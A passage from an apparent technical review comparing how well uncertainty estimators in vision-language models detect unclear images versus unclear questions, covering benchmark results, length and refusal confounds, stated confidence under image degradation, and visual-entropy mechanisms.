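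The agreement between models is good evidence that text leads on this set of items, but much weaker evidence that it leads on unclear questions in general. Text is ahead on eight models and level on the ninth. If the models were independent tests and either modality were equally likely to lead, all eight would favor the same one only once in 128 tries. But all nine models saw the same photos and questions, so if these unclear questions happen to be easy to detect, every model will show a text lead. Six of the nine models also come from two families, Qwen and Gemini.

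InternVL3.5-8B is the only model for which the four scores, on average, detect unclear images better than unclear questions. Semantic entropy detects unclear questions better by 0.03, but lexical similarity detects unclear images better by 0.01, DegMat by 0.04 and LUQ by 0.09.

### White-box and black-box scores

Wang and colleagues could compute all nine general-purpose scores on the six open models. The table gives each score's average AUROC and the number of models on which its AUROC for text was higher than, level with or lower than its AUROC for images.

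| Score | Image | Text | Text ahead / level / behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability (MSP) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| P(True) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1 / 0 / 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.86 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.79 | 0.83 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
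| DegMat | 0.75 | 0.78 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| LUQ | 0.71 | 0.72 | 4 / 0 / 2 |

Sequence probability (MSP) detects unclear questions better than unclear images, by about the same margin as semantic entropy. MSP uses only the token probabilities of a single greedy answer, while semantic entropy compares repeated answers using an entailment classifier that takes only text as input. The similar margin is evidence against the classifier being the cause of semantic entropy's better performance on text.

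PMI detects unclear images better on four models and unclear questions better on two. The individual gaps are large, ranging from 0.12 in favour of images on Qwen3.5-9B to 0.08 in favour of questions on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These results deserve little weight because the software's "no input" probabilities still depend on the image and question.

P(True) tended to rank unclear inputs as safer than clean ones in 11 of the 18 combinations of open model and source, where its AUROC was below the 0.5 expected by chance. On Gemma 4 12B it scored 0.29 for images and 0.26 for text. Refusals are a plausible reason. If a model answers "the photo is too blurry to read" and the second prompt asks whether that is true, the right reply is "true", so the uncertainty score is low. When Wang and colleagues asked for a short phrase instead, the models refused less often and Gemma's AUROC for images rose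 to 0.79. Refusals can't explain the scores of 0.27 and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the second prompt contained only the question because the researchers had not stored the model's answers.

Model size may also affect how well P(True) works. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) tested how well it separates wrong answers from right ones on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. P(True) was unreliable on small models and improved with size. On long answers from the largest models, it reached 0.76, ahead of every sampling-based score. But a large model can still score poorly, as the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did on VizWiz, with 0.40 for images and 0.39 for text.

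The best score also differs between open and closed models. Semantic entropy is best in 15 of the 18 open-model combinations but in only one of the nine for Gemini, where lexical similarity is usually best. Part of the reason may be that semantic entropy uses token probabilities on the open models but only counts of answers on Gemini. On the three Gemini models, lexical similarity detects unclear questions better than unclear images by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.07, and semantic entropy differs in the same direction.

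### How the claim changed

The first version of the benchmark paper, from February 2026, made a stronger claim. It covered four models (Kosmos-2, LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini), reported "clear modality-specific specialization" and described image uncertainty as consistently the hardest kind to detect. With semantic entropy, detection scores were higher for text uncertainty than for image uncertainty by 0.10 on both Kosmos-2 and LLaVA, 0.04 on Qwen-VL and 0.15 on GPT-4o-mini.

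The results in that version support only part of this. Semantic entropy did worst on images for two of the four models and on cross-modal items for the other two. The paper gave an average AUROC of 0.55 on LLaVA as an example of the difficulty of images, but the nine values in its table average 0.59, compared with 0.56 for LLaVA's text items. The first version also reported F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unclear with the share of unclear items that the score flags. It chose the best threshold on the same items it used for evaluation. Many of the F1 values were 0.67, the result of flagging every item when half are unclear. The revision chooses thresholds on separate items.

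In the revised version of November 2026, cross-modal items are the hardest for semantic entropy on eight of the nine models. The exception is Gemma 4 12B, where semantic entropy scores 0.77 on images and 0.81 on cross-modal items. On two of the eight (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite), it scores less than 0.015 lower on cross-modal items than on images, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The conclusion changed mainly because the models changed. Wang and colleagues kept the original Qwen runs, and the image and text figures for Qwen are identical in both versions. They replaced the other three models with eight newer ones.

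In a separate experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSP, perplexity, mean token entropy and semantic entropy all detected unclear images better than unclear questions, by up to 0.05. The first version reported the opposite for LLaVA with semantic entropy. The later experiment sampled five answers instead of ten, which may account for some of the difference, but either way LLaVA is a poor example of a model whose unclear questions are easier to detect.

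### Does the model matter more than the source?

Wang and colleagues divided the variation in 27 AUROCs (nine models by three sources) into parts due to the source, the model and a remainder. For the four-score mean, the source accounts for 57% of the variation, the model for 25% and the remainder for 18%. For semantic entropy alone, the model accounts for more of the variation (55%) than the source (33%).

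These shares are imprecise. For the four-score mean, the interval is 32% to 68% for the source and 14% to 47% for the model, so neither clearly dominates. Some of the model's share for semantic entropy may also come from calculating it differently on open and closed models.

Most of the 57% comes from the cross-modal items being hard, so it is not evidence of a strong bias towards text. In the published AUROCs, the difference between text and images alone accounts for about 9% of the total variation, on both the four-score mean and semantic entropy. Knowing which model is used helps more in predicting how well an estimator will detect an unclear photo than knowing that the problem is in the photo.

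### Answer length and refusals

A word count can look like an uncertainty estimator if a model responds to sharp photos with descriptions and to blurred ones with apologies, because the two kinds of answer differ in length. On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separates image items from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, while the best of the nine estimators reaches 0.77. Length also beats every estimator on the image items for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.78) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.84).

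Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a related problem in text-only models. Semantic entropy can depend on answer length, as MSP does, when it uses sequence probabilities. If the method that marks answers right or wrong also favours short answers, its errors correlate with the uncertainty score. This biases the AUROC, and more data won't remove the bias. In their tests, answer length was competitive with real estimators when the marking relied on word overlap, but ranked last when another language model marked the answers.

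The VizWiz labels come from crowd workers who never saw the models' answers, so the marking can't cause this problem here. But a high AUROC could still mean only that the model writes differently about unclear inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the AUROCs of the four sampling-based scores in two ways. First, they compared clean and unclear items only when their answers had the same number of words. Second, they estimated how the score changes with length on answers to clean items and subtracted that trend. They then tested whether the lower of the two results was above 0.60, correcting for the number of tests. They had fixed this threshold in advance for three of the models.

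The table shows results for length alone, then for the best sampling-based score after controlling for length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's values come from a new run because the original run stored no answers.

| Model | Length alone, image / text | After length control, image / text | Image items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.77 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 63% |
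| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.51 / 0.78 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 24% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 19% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 8% |

Detection of unclear questions remains at 0.72 or higher on all nine models. Detection of unclear images is less robust. Wang and colleagues could not show that it stays above 0.60 on Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On Gemma and Pro, adding the uncertainty score to a classifier that already uses answer length barely changes its performance (+0.01 and −0.01).

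The average text lead grows from 0.05 for semantic entropy to 0.08 for the best score after length control, but most of it is on models that often refuse to answer. The lead averages 0.14 on the four models that refused at least 46% of the image items and 0.03 on the other five. InternVL3.5-8B may offer the cleanest comparison, because it refused only 8% of the image items and its answer length carries no information about image quality. InternVL3.5-8B shows no text lead after length control.

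Consistent refusals could produce this pattern. Suppose a photo is unreadable and all ten sampled answers amount to "I can't read this". They have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero, the same score a confident answer would get. The estimator misses the unclear image, but the user still learns of the problem from the answer. The estimators' better detection of unclear questions on these models may therefore depend less on how they treat images than on how consistently the models decline bad photos. Nine models are too few to establish this, and they differ in many ways besides their refusal rates.

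The drop to 0.51 on Gemini 3.1 Pro is also fragile, because it depends on measuring length after cutting each answer to its first 20 tokens. The figure is 0.66 with the length of the full answer, and 0.73 if the comparison uses only lengths shared by at least five clean and five image answers. A safe reading is that the score adds little to length on Pro's image items, but nobody has shown that it adds nothing.

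Another objection is that length control removes part of the signal if models write more because they are unsure. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of vision-language models that interpret chest X-rays, found that response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models. A classifier that used only length reached 0.843, and adding confidence, query type and patient group raised it to just 0.858. Length was the best predictor available, so it would be odd for a hospital that wants to catch bad reports to discard it.

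However, answer length can track errors without affecting uncertainty scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined text-only models on a dataset whose answers varied widely in length. For one model, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.85 in the longest, but uncertainty scores showed no consistent dependence on length. Researchers therefore have to check whether length is a confound for each model and dataset. Controlling for length seems right for measuring what an estimator adds to what users can already see in an answer, such as its length, but wrong for testing only whether users have any warning of an error.

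### Asking for a short answer

If refusals and long answers explain why estimators detect unclear questions better than unclear images, a prompt that discourages both should narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues asked four models the same 572 VizWiz questions again, adding "Answer with a short phrase." to the end of each. The models' refusal rates on low-quality images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%.

The AUROC of each model's best score changed as follows:

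| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Under the original prompt, text leads images by about 0.07 on average across these four models, using the best score for each source. The prompt changes reduce that lead to about 0.01. On Gemma the order reverses, with images at 0.88 and text at about 0.80, and answer length no longer beats every score on the image items. This is the strongest evidence against a built-in bias toward text in the estimators, because a single sentence in the prompt removes most of the lead.

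Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't fit the explanation, since it refused half of the image items under the original prompt and gained nothing from the short one. Some of the changes are also sampling noise, because the answers to the original prompt for Gemma and the Gemini models came from an earlier run with different random seeds. Placing the instruction before the question made much less difference, raising the best image score by 0.02 to 0.06 and the best text score by 0.01 to 0.04.

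The prompt also affects which estimator is best. This agrees with Seifi and colleagues, who tested how well estimators separate right from wrong answers at different lengths. On short answers, the largest token entropy in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.75 and semantic entropy 0.73. On long answers, semantic entropy stayed at 0.72 while token entropy fell to 0.57. Semantic entropy is particularly weak on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples typically formed only 1.4 to 2.3 groups, leaving little variation to measure. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduced the AUROC of the same token entropy on short answers from 0.75 to 0.62, because nearly all of the probability was on one token. A comparison between images and text therefore applies to a particular estimator, prompt and temperature, and could change with any of them.

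### Cut-off answers and a different sampler

Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer. Under the original prompt, this limit truncated between 84% and 97% of the VizWiz answers from five of the six open models. A truncated answer may end at "The image shows a white plastic bottle standing on a kitchen counter, with a label that", before it reaches the dose the user asked about. The estimator then scores the model's uncertainty about how to describe the scene. The limit also makes most of these models' answers about equally long, so the length control has little variation to use.

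The separate experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and allowed greedy answers of up to 128 tokens. On Qwen, MSP still did better on text than on images, at 0.82 against 0.78. Semantic entropy with five samples did better on text by 0.02 with a 32-token limit, but by less than 0.01 with a 128-token limit. So the short limit doesn't cause text's lead, at least for MSP, though longer answers may reduce it for semantic entropy.

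Gemini 3.8 Flash used part of its output allowance on hidden reasoning even with its thinking mode switched off, so its visible answer was incomplete on 18% of the clean VizWiz and CLEVR inputs that the researchers checked.

The software that draws the samples also matters, even with the same temperature. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B results come from an older sampler, so Wang and colleagues ran the model again with the one that they used for the others:

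| Score | Original, image / text | New run, image / text |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| DegMat | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| LUQ | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.77 |

Changing the sampler raises LUQ's AUROC by 0.16 on images and by up to 0.17 on cross-modal items, which is more than text's lead on any of the nine models. But the AUROCs for images and text change together, so the difference between them changes by no more than about 0.02 for any score. The choice of sampler therefore matters a lot for judging whether LUQ is a good estimator, but much less for the comparison between sources.

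Chance variation between sets of sampled answers can change the ranking of estimators that perform similarly. When the researchers drew a second set of ten answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a different estimator did best on the cross-modal items, although the leader on the first set had been ahead by 0.04. For the least stable combination of estimator and source on that model, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.52.

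### Are the cross-modal items just worded differently?

Differences in wording alone don't seem to explain the cross-modal AUROCs, because items that differed only in wording scored no higher than clean ones after Wang and colleagues matched the two sets.

Without matching, the AUROCs were between 0.30 and 0.43 across three models and four scores, so the scores tended to rate the wording-only items as less uncertain than the clean ones. This happened because about a fifth of the crowd answers for the clean items were "unanswerable", compared with 1.9% for the wording-only items. Wang and colleagues added the matching after seeing this result, and it left only 73 clean items.

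A second check compares items within the cross-modal subset. In 20 of its 122 items, most workers did not give synonyms as a reason for the disagreement. The scores separated these 20 from clean items about as well as they separated the other 102, with median AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.72 respectively. Twenty items is a small sample, but if synonyms explained the cross-modal results, the AUROC for these items should have been clearly lower.

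### The missing match for difficulty

Wang and colleagues never matched the image and text items for difficulty, and a modest mismatch could produce the whole text lead. Suppose that semantic entropy detects truly unreadable photos exactly as well as unclear questions, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the model can read some of the supposedly unclear photos as easily as clean ones. A readable photo scores higher than a clean one only half the time. If 15% of the photos are readable, the AUROC for images is

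0.85 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

which is the observed average. That is about 22 of the 150 photos. The larger lead on Gemini 3.1 Pro would need about 41% of the photos to be readable to that model, which is harder to believe, though its frequent refusals offer another explanation.

The labels can't settle this, because the votes don't record how severe a problem was and many text items probably have a second problem. Researchers could instead use VizWiz's crowd answers to pair image and text items on which equally many people answered "unanswerable", and compare the AUROCs again.

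## Does a model's stated confidence fall when an input gets worse?

A small model's stated confidence often doesn't fall when the image gets worse. Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. In tests on small open models, this number usually stays near 0.9 while accuracy falls to the level of guessing, though a few models do lower it. No one appears to have made the question less clear and asked for a number in the same way, so this evidence can't show a bias towards text.

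### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to add a sentence to the question asking for it. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) uses the instruction "rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%". Other researchers ask for step-by-step reasoning first, or ask for the number in a second prompt after the model has answered. Subtracting the stated confidence from 100% gives an uncertainty score.

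For closed models, stated confidence is often the uncertainty signal that takes the least computation. It adds a few words to a single reply, whereas semantic entropy needs several sampled answers and an entailment classifier. It also works without token probabilities, which P(True) requires. But the model generates the number like any other text, and some models leave it out.

Researchers often grade stated confidence by its expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If it says 90% every time and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

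### Early tests on closed models

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 78 questions, degrading the images with noise, blur and JPEG compression at five strengths. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. When they asked GPT-4V what was on a sheep, it correctly answered that there was a tag on its ear and stated 95% confidence. After they added moderate noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual and again stated 95% confidence.

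On the easier questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of damage, and the gap tended to widen as the damage increased. These averages leave out refusals, which warn the user but aren't recorded as low confidence. GPT-4V refused to answer questions about blurred images much more often than the other two models, and it also had the lowest calibration error.

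The companies did not provide token probabilities for these models, so the researchers could not check whether a better signal existed inside them.

### Food photographs in bad light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) made that comparison on two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models identified the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Each photo was shown clean and with six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution), each at three strengths, which gave 3,800 predictions across the two models. The internal signal was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

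Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows its accuracy and how well each signal separated right from wrong answers on clean photos and at the strongest level of each of four kinds of damage.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
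| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Five of the six kinds of damage barely test whether confidence falls when it should, because accuracy stayed at 0.87 or higher and a constant confidence of 0.9 was about right on average. The sixth, severe low light, is a much better test. Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, and accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and token probability by only 0.057. Token probability also lost most of its ability to pick out wrong answers, so a threshold on either signal would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

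The sample is small and contains few errors. With an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photos, the clean condition has one wrong answer, and its AUROC of 0.92 means only that this answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the correct ones. Ferdous names four conditions where the 95% intervals for the two signals do not overlap and calls the difference statistically robust, but all four also have an accuracy of 0.99. Motion blur and loss of resolution at full strength give better evidence, because they have about seven and eight errors and their intervals don't overlap either.

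The prompt may also have kept the stated confidence constant. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photos and kept the only one that made Qwen give both an answer and a confidence in the required format. That prompt contained a worked example with a confidence of 85, which Qwen may have partly imitated. SmolVLM gave a usable number in one of fifteen attempts, so the finding about stated confidence comes from one model and one prompt. SmolVLM's token probability did show the same failure in low light, where accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 and the AUROC was 0.54.

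### Does a larger model do better?

A companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same task and kinds of damage, for 5,700 predictions. Two were quantized, which means they stored their weights with less precision (4 bits instead of 16) to save memory. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions.

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
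| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a usable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At the same precision, the larger model has a much better token-probability signal and slightly better stated confidence, so the gap between the two signals grows from 0.19 to 0.29. The comparison of stated confidence is rough because the small quantized model gave no confidence number in about a third of its replies. Even so, the 7B model's stated confidence was close to useless in low light, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.56. Quantization reduced accuracy only a little but weakened the token-probability signal much more.

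Larger model size did make token probability a more reliable measure of confidence on darkened photos. Ferdous set a token-probability threshold that let the 7B model answer on 90% of clean photos, then applied the same threshold to severely darkened ones. The model answered on 39% of them, all correctly.

The two studies report different accuracies in severe low light. The 2B model at 16-bit precision scores 0.22 in the first study and 0.60 in the second, although both describe the same kind of photos and the same damage. Ferdous doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the second study gives credit for a bare dish name without the required "Answer:" label, while the first describes extracting answers by that label. If so, some of the drop in accuracy in the first study came from the model failing to follow the format.

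### Fog, murky water and a blank picture

A larger test supports the main finding without relying on food photos or a single prompt. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box, with four options, using up to 1,000 everyday photos. They added simulated fog to the photos and thickened it until visibility was about 2 metres. Each table cell gives the value on clean photos and then in the thickest fog.

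| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 → 0.24 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.96 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 0.95 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 → 0.25 | none given | 0.70 → 0.38 |

For three of the four models that gave a number, stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Results for simulated murky water were similar. When the researchers replaced the photo with a plain grey rectangle, average stated confidence for the same three models was still 0.90 or more.

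Changing the prompt didn't fix this. On 300 of the photos, two models were told to report low confidence if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence was 0.96 with this instruction and 0.90 without it.

Qwen3-VL-4B is the exception, and its stated confidence fell further than its token probability. Ferdous found the reverse in the older Qwen2-VL family, so token probability isn't always the more responsive signal. The type of question matters too. When Fauzan and Surya asked InternVL3.5-2B to confirm or deny what the object was, its stated confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.40 in the same fog.

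The models could often detect when an image was too unclear to answer from. When given a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four models other than SmolVLM2 chose it on 85% to 97% of questions at a visibility of about 8 metres. SmolVLM2's result is meaningless because it also chose this option on 96% of clean photos. When the option read "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B's rate fell from 85% to 53%. On yes-or-no questions, the models rarely chose the option and mostly answered "no".

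Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, offer a partial explanation for the flat confidence scores. They replaced the image description in Qwen3-VL-4B's reasoning with a different one and measured how its confidence changed. The change was negligible in about 40% of cases, and in 82% to 90% of cases for a model trained with *VL-Calibration*, which separates visual confidence from reasoning confidence. Hiding all of the reasoning raised confidence. If confidence depends so little on the model's own description of the image, it is unlikely to fall reliably when the image gets worse.

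Token probability has a similar weakness. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but a confidence measure based on token probabilities stayed stable. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples of wrong answers that had a probability above 0.99 and did not change when the relevant part of the image was removed. Token probability therefore seems the better choice for mild damage, but users can't rely on it for severe damage.

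### Models that reason with images

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence was better calibrated in o3 and o4-mini, two closed OpenAI models that can use images in their reasoning steps. On difficult questions about images from many academic subjects, ECE was 0.047 for o3 and 0.174 for o4-mini, compared with 0.245 for the text-reasoning model o1, 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and 0.496 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The advantage was smaller on some tasks, and its cause is hard to determine from only two such models, both from one company.

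The same study comes closest to a fair comparison of image and text. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problem as either an image or text, for example a function's graph or its equation. The table shows the overall ECE.

| Model | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |

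Most models are worse calibrated on pictures than on text, though o3 is an exception. But a model that always states the same confidence would also show this gap if it made more mistakes on pictures. On mathematics problems shown as pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 60.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.353. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.96. In that case it failed to lower its confidence for a harder format, which is a different problem from lowering it less for an unclear picture than for an unclear question.

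### Missing evidence and impossible questions

The studies of damaged images change only the image, so they can show that stated confidence is insensitive to image quality but not that it favours text. For example, a model that always outputs a confidence of 0.9 has no modality bias, because its confidence would also stay at 0.9 if the question were garbled.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) varied both inputs, but it measured whether models declined to answer, not their stated confidence. It contains 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version of a simulated physics video and question. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable version hides the outcome behind a wall or cuts the video before an unpredictable outcome, such as the roll of a die. In the other half, the video stays intact but the question has no answer.

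Under a prompt that did not mention declining, all sixteen models declined impossible questions more often than videos with missing evidence, typically about four times as often. The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Model | Outcome cut off | Question with a false premise | Outcome hidden by a wall | Question about an unobservable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 54.6% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
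| GPT-5 Pro | 0.4% | 23.8% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.0% | 63.5% | 11.0% | 40.7% |

A model can detect some false premises, such as a question about the weight of a colour, from the words alone, but it has to understand the scene to recognise that a falling ball could land anywhere. Pramono and colleagues did not match these two kinds of fault for difficulty, and for most models the gap is much smaller when the question asks about a detail that nobody could see in the video. The fourfold figure is therefore evidence that models decline to answer more readily for some faulty questions than for some faulty videos, but it is a poor estimate of any general preference for text.

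The low rates are partly due to the models' tendency to answer rather than decline. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the average rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro declined unanswerable items rose from 30% to 83%. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B could also separate answerable from unanswerable items, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. They did about as well on items where the model had made up an answer.

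*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) comes closer to testing stated confidence on both inputs. Nine models judged whether something was visible in a photo and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. For each of 100 scenes, Tripathi made a small change to the photo, such as moving closer to a sign, and a small change to the question. Six of the nine models handled the question change more reliably than the photo change. But in the main test, each change reverses the correct answer and leaves it just as clear, so a model should stay confident.

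## Why might an estimator miss uncertainty in one input?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could make an estimator miss uncertainty in an image or a question, but no experiment has shown that any of them causes a modality bias. A model may favor one reading of an ambiguous image so strongly that repeated sampling produces no other. Rewording a question can change the answers more than adding slight noise to the image does. A model may also base its answer on learned language patterns, accompanying text or its own written reasoning, regardless of what the image shows.

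Some of the evidence comes from interventions. Researchers added noise to images, masked words in a model's reasoning or averaged over altered prompts, and measured the effect on an uncertainty score. The link between confident visual representations and uniform answers is so far only a correlation. The experiments on trust in text also used interventions, but researchers measured the effect on the model's answers, not on an uncertainty score.

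### Unclear images that get the same answer every time

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, and an ambiguous image can cause such errors. The model computes the same vectors from the image for every sample, so if those vectors favour one reading of the image, the samples will all tend to give that reading.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag that a model calls a pouch. Every sampled answer is "pouch", so the semantic entropy is 0. If the model gives "pouch" a probability of 0.99, ten independent draws will all say "pouch" about 90% of the time, compared with only 3% at a probability of 0.7. When the researchers altered the picture slightly, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". If ten answers split six, three and one, the entropy would be 0.90.

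To find out whether confident visual representations go with uniform answers, the researchers looked at the vectors for the image patches, called visual tokens, in the model's last layer. They multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the patch were a word that the model was about to write. The visual entropy of an image is the average over its N visual tokens:

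H_vis = (1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σᵥ zᵢ(v) log zᵢ(v)

Here zᵢ(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v for patch i. A patch's entropy is low when nearly all its probability is on one token, such as "pouch", and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

One test of semantic entropy used VILP, a dataset in which the wording suggests one answer and the picture shows another. VILP has 300 easy images and two adversarial variants of each. The test kept only the adversarial items that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly, so a good uncertainty score should be high on all of them. It then compared the 20% of these items with the lowest visual entropy to the 20% with the highest. Semantic entropy was high only in the group with high visual entropy. It stayed low in the other group, where the visual tokens indicated confidence, even though those answers were also wrong.

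That comparison is correlational, so Huy and colleagues also added slight noise to the images and measured how much semantic entropy rose. They repeated this with a second model and with *VLMs Are Biased*, a dataset of misleading images that tend to elicit memorised answers.

| Model and dataset | Mean rise in semantic entropy | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, VILP | 0.163 | 0.020 |
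| Gemma 3, VILP | 0.094 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VLMs Are Biased | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3, VLMs Are Biased | 0.092 | 0.106 |

All four changes are increases, but none would be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. An entropy near zero also has little room to fall. But adding image noise made semantic entropy better at detecting wrong answers, so the noise probably does more than raise every score equally.

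The experiment is fairly good evidence that small image changes can bring out alternative answers that sampling alone misses, but weaker evidence about why sampling misses them. The wording of VILP's questions pushes models towards the wrong answer, so the uniform answers could come from the question as much as from the visual tokens. The researchers also changed the pixels rather than the visual entropy itself, and editing an image affects every later step in the model's processing.

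Visual entropy is also only a rough measure of how clearly a model sees what the question asks about. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that visual tokens can't use a question that comes after them, so their projections onto the vocabulary depend only on the image. A sharp photo of a kitchen with one unreadable label could therefore have low visual entropy, even if the question is about the label. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) adds that the logit lens misses low-level features such as position and colour.

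The projection works better on some models than on others. *LatentLens* (2026) found that it made fewer than 25% of visual tokens interpretable in the lower layers of every model tested. In later layers, the share rose to 60–80% for models built on the OLMo language model, but three other combinations of language model and image encoder showed no such improvement. An uninterpretable token can still have low entropy, and the measure would then count it as a sign that the model is confident about the image.

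*VL-Calibration* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that an estimator can miss uncertainty in one input. It manually reviewed 1,000 answers and found that most of the confident wrong ones involved visual details that the model had misread or invented. The rest mostly came from prior assumptions that overrode the image. Sorting errors this way shows what went wrong in the answer but not which internal process made the model confident.

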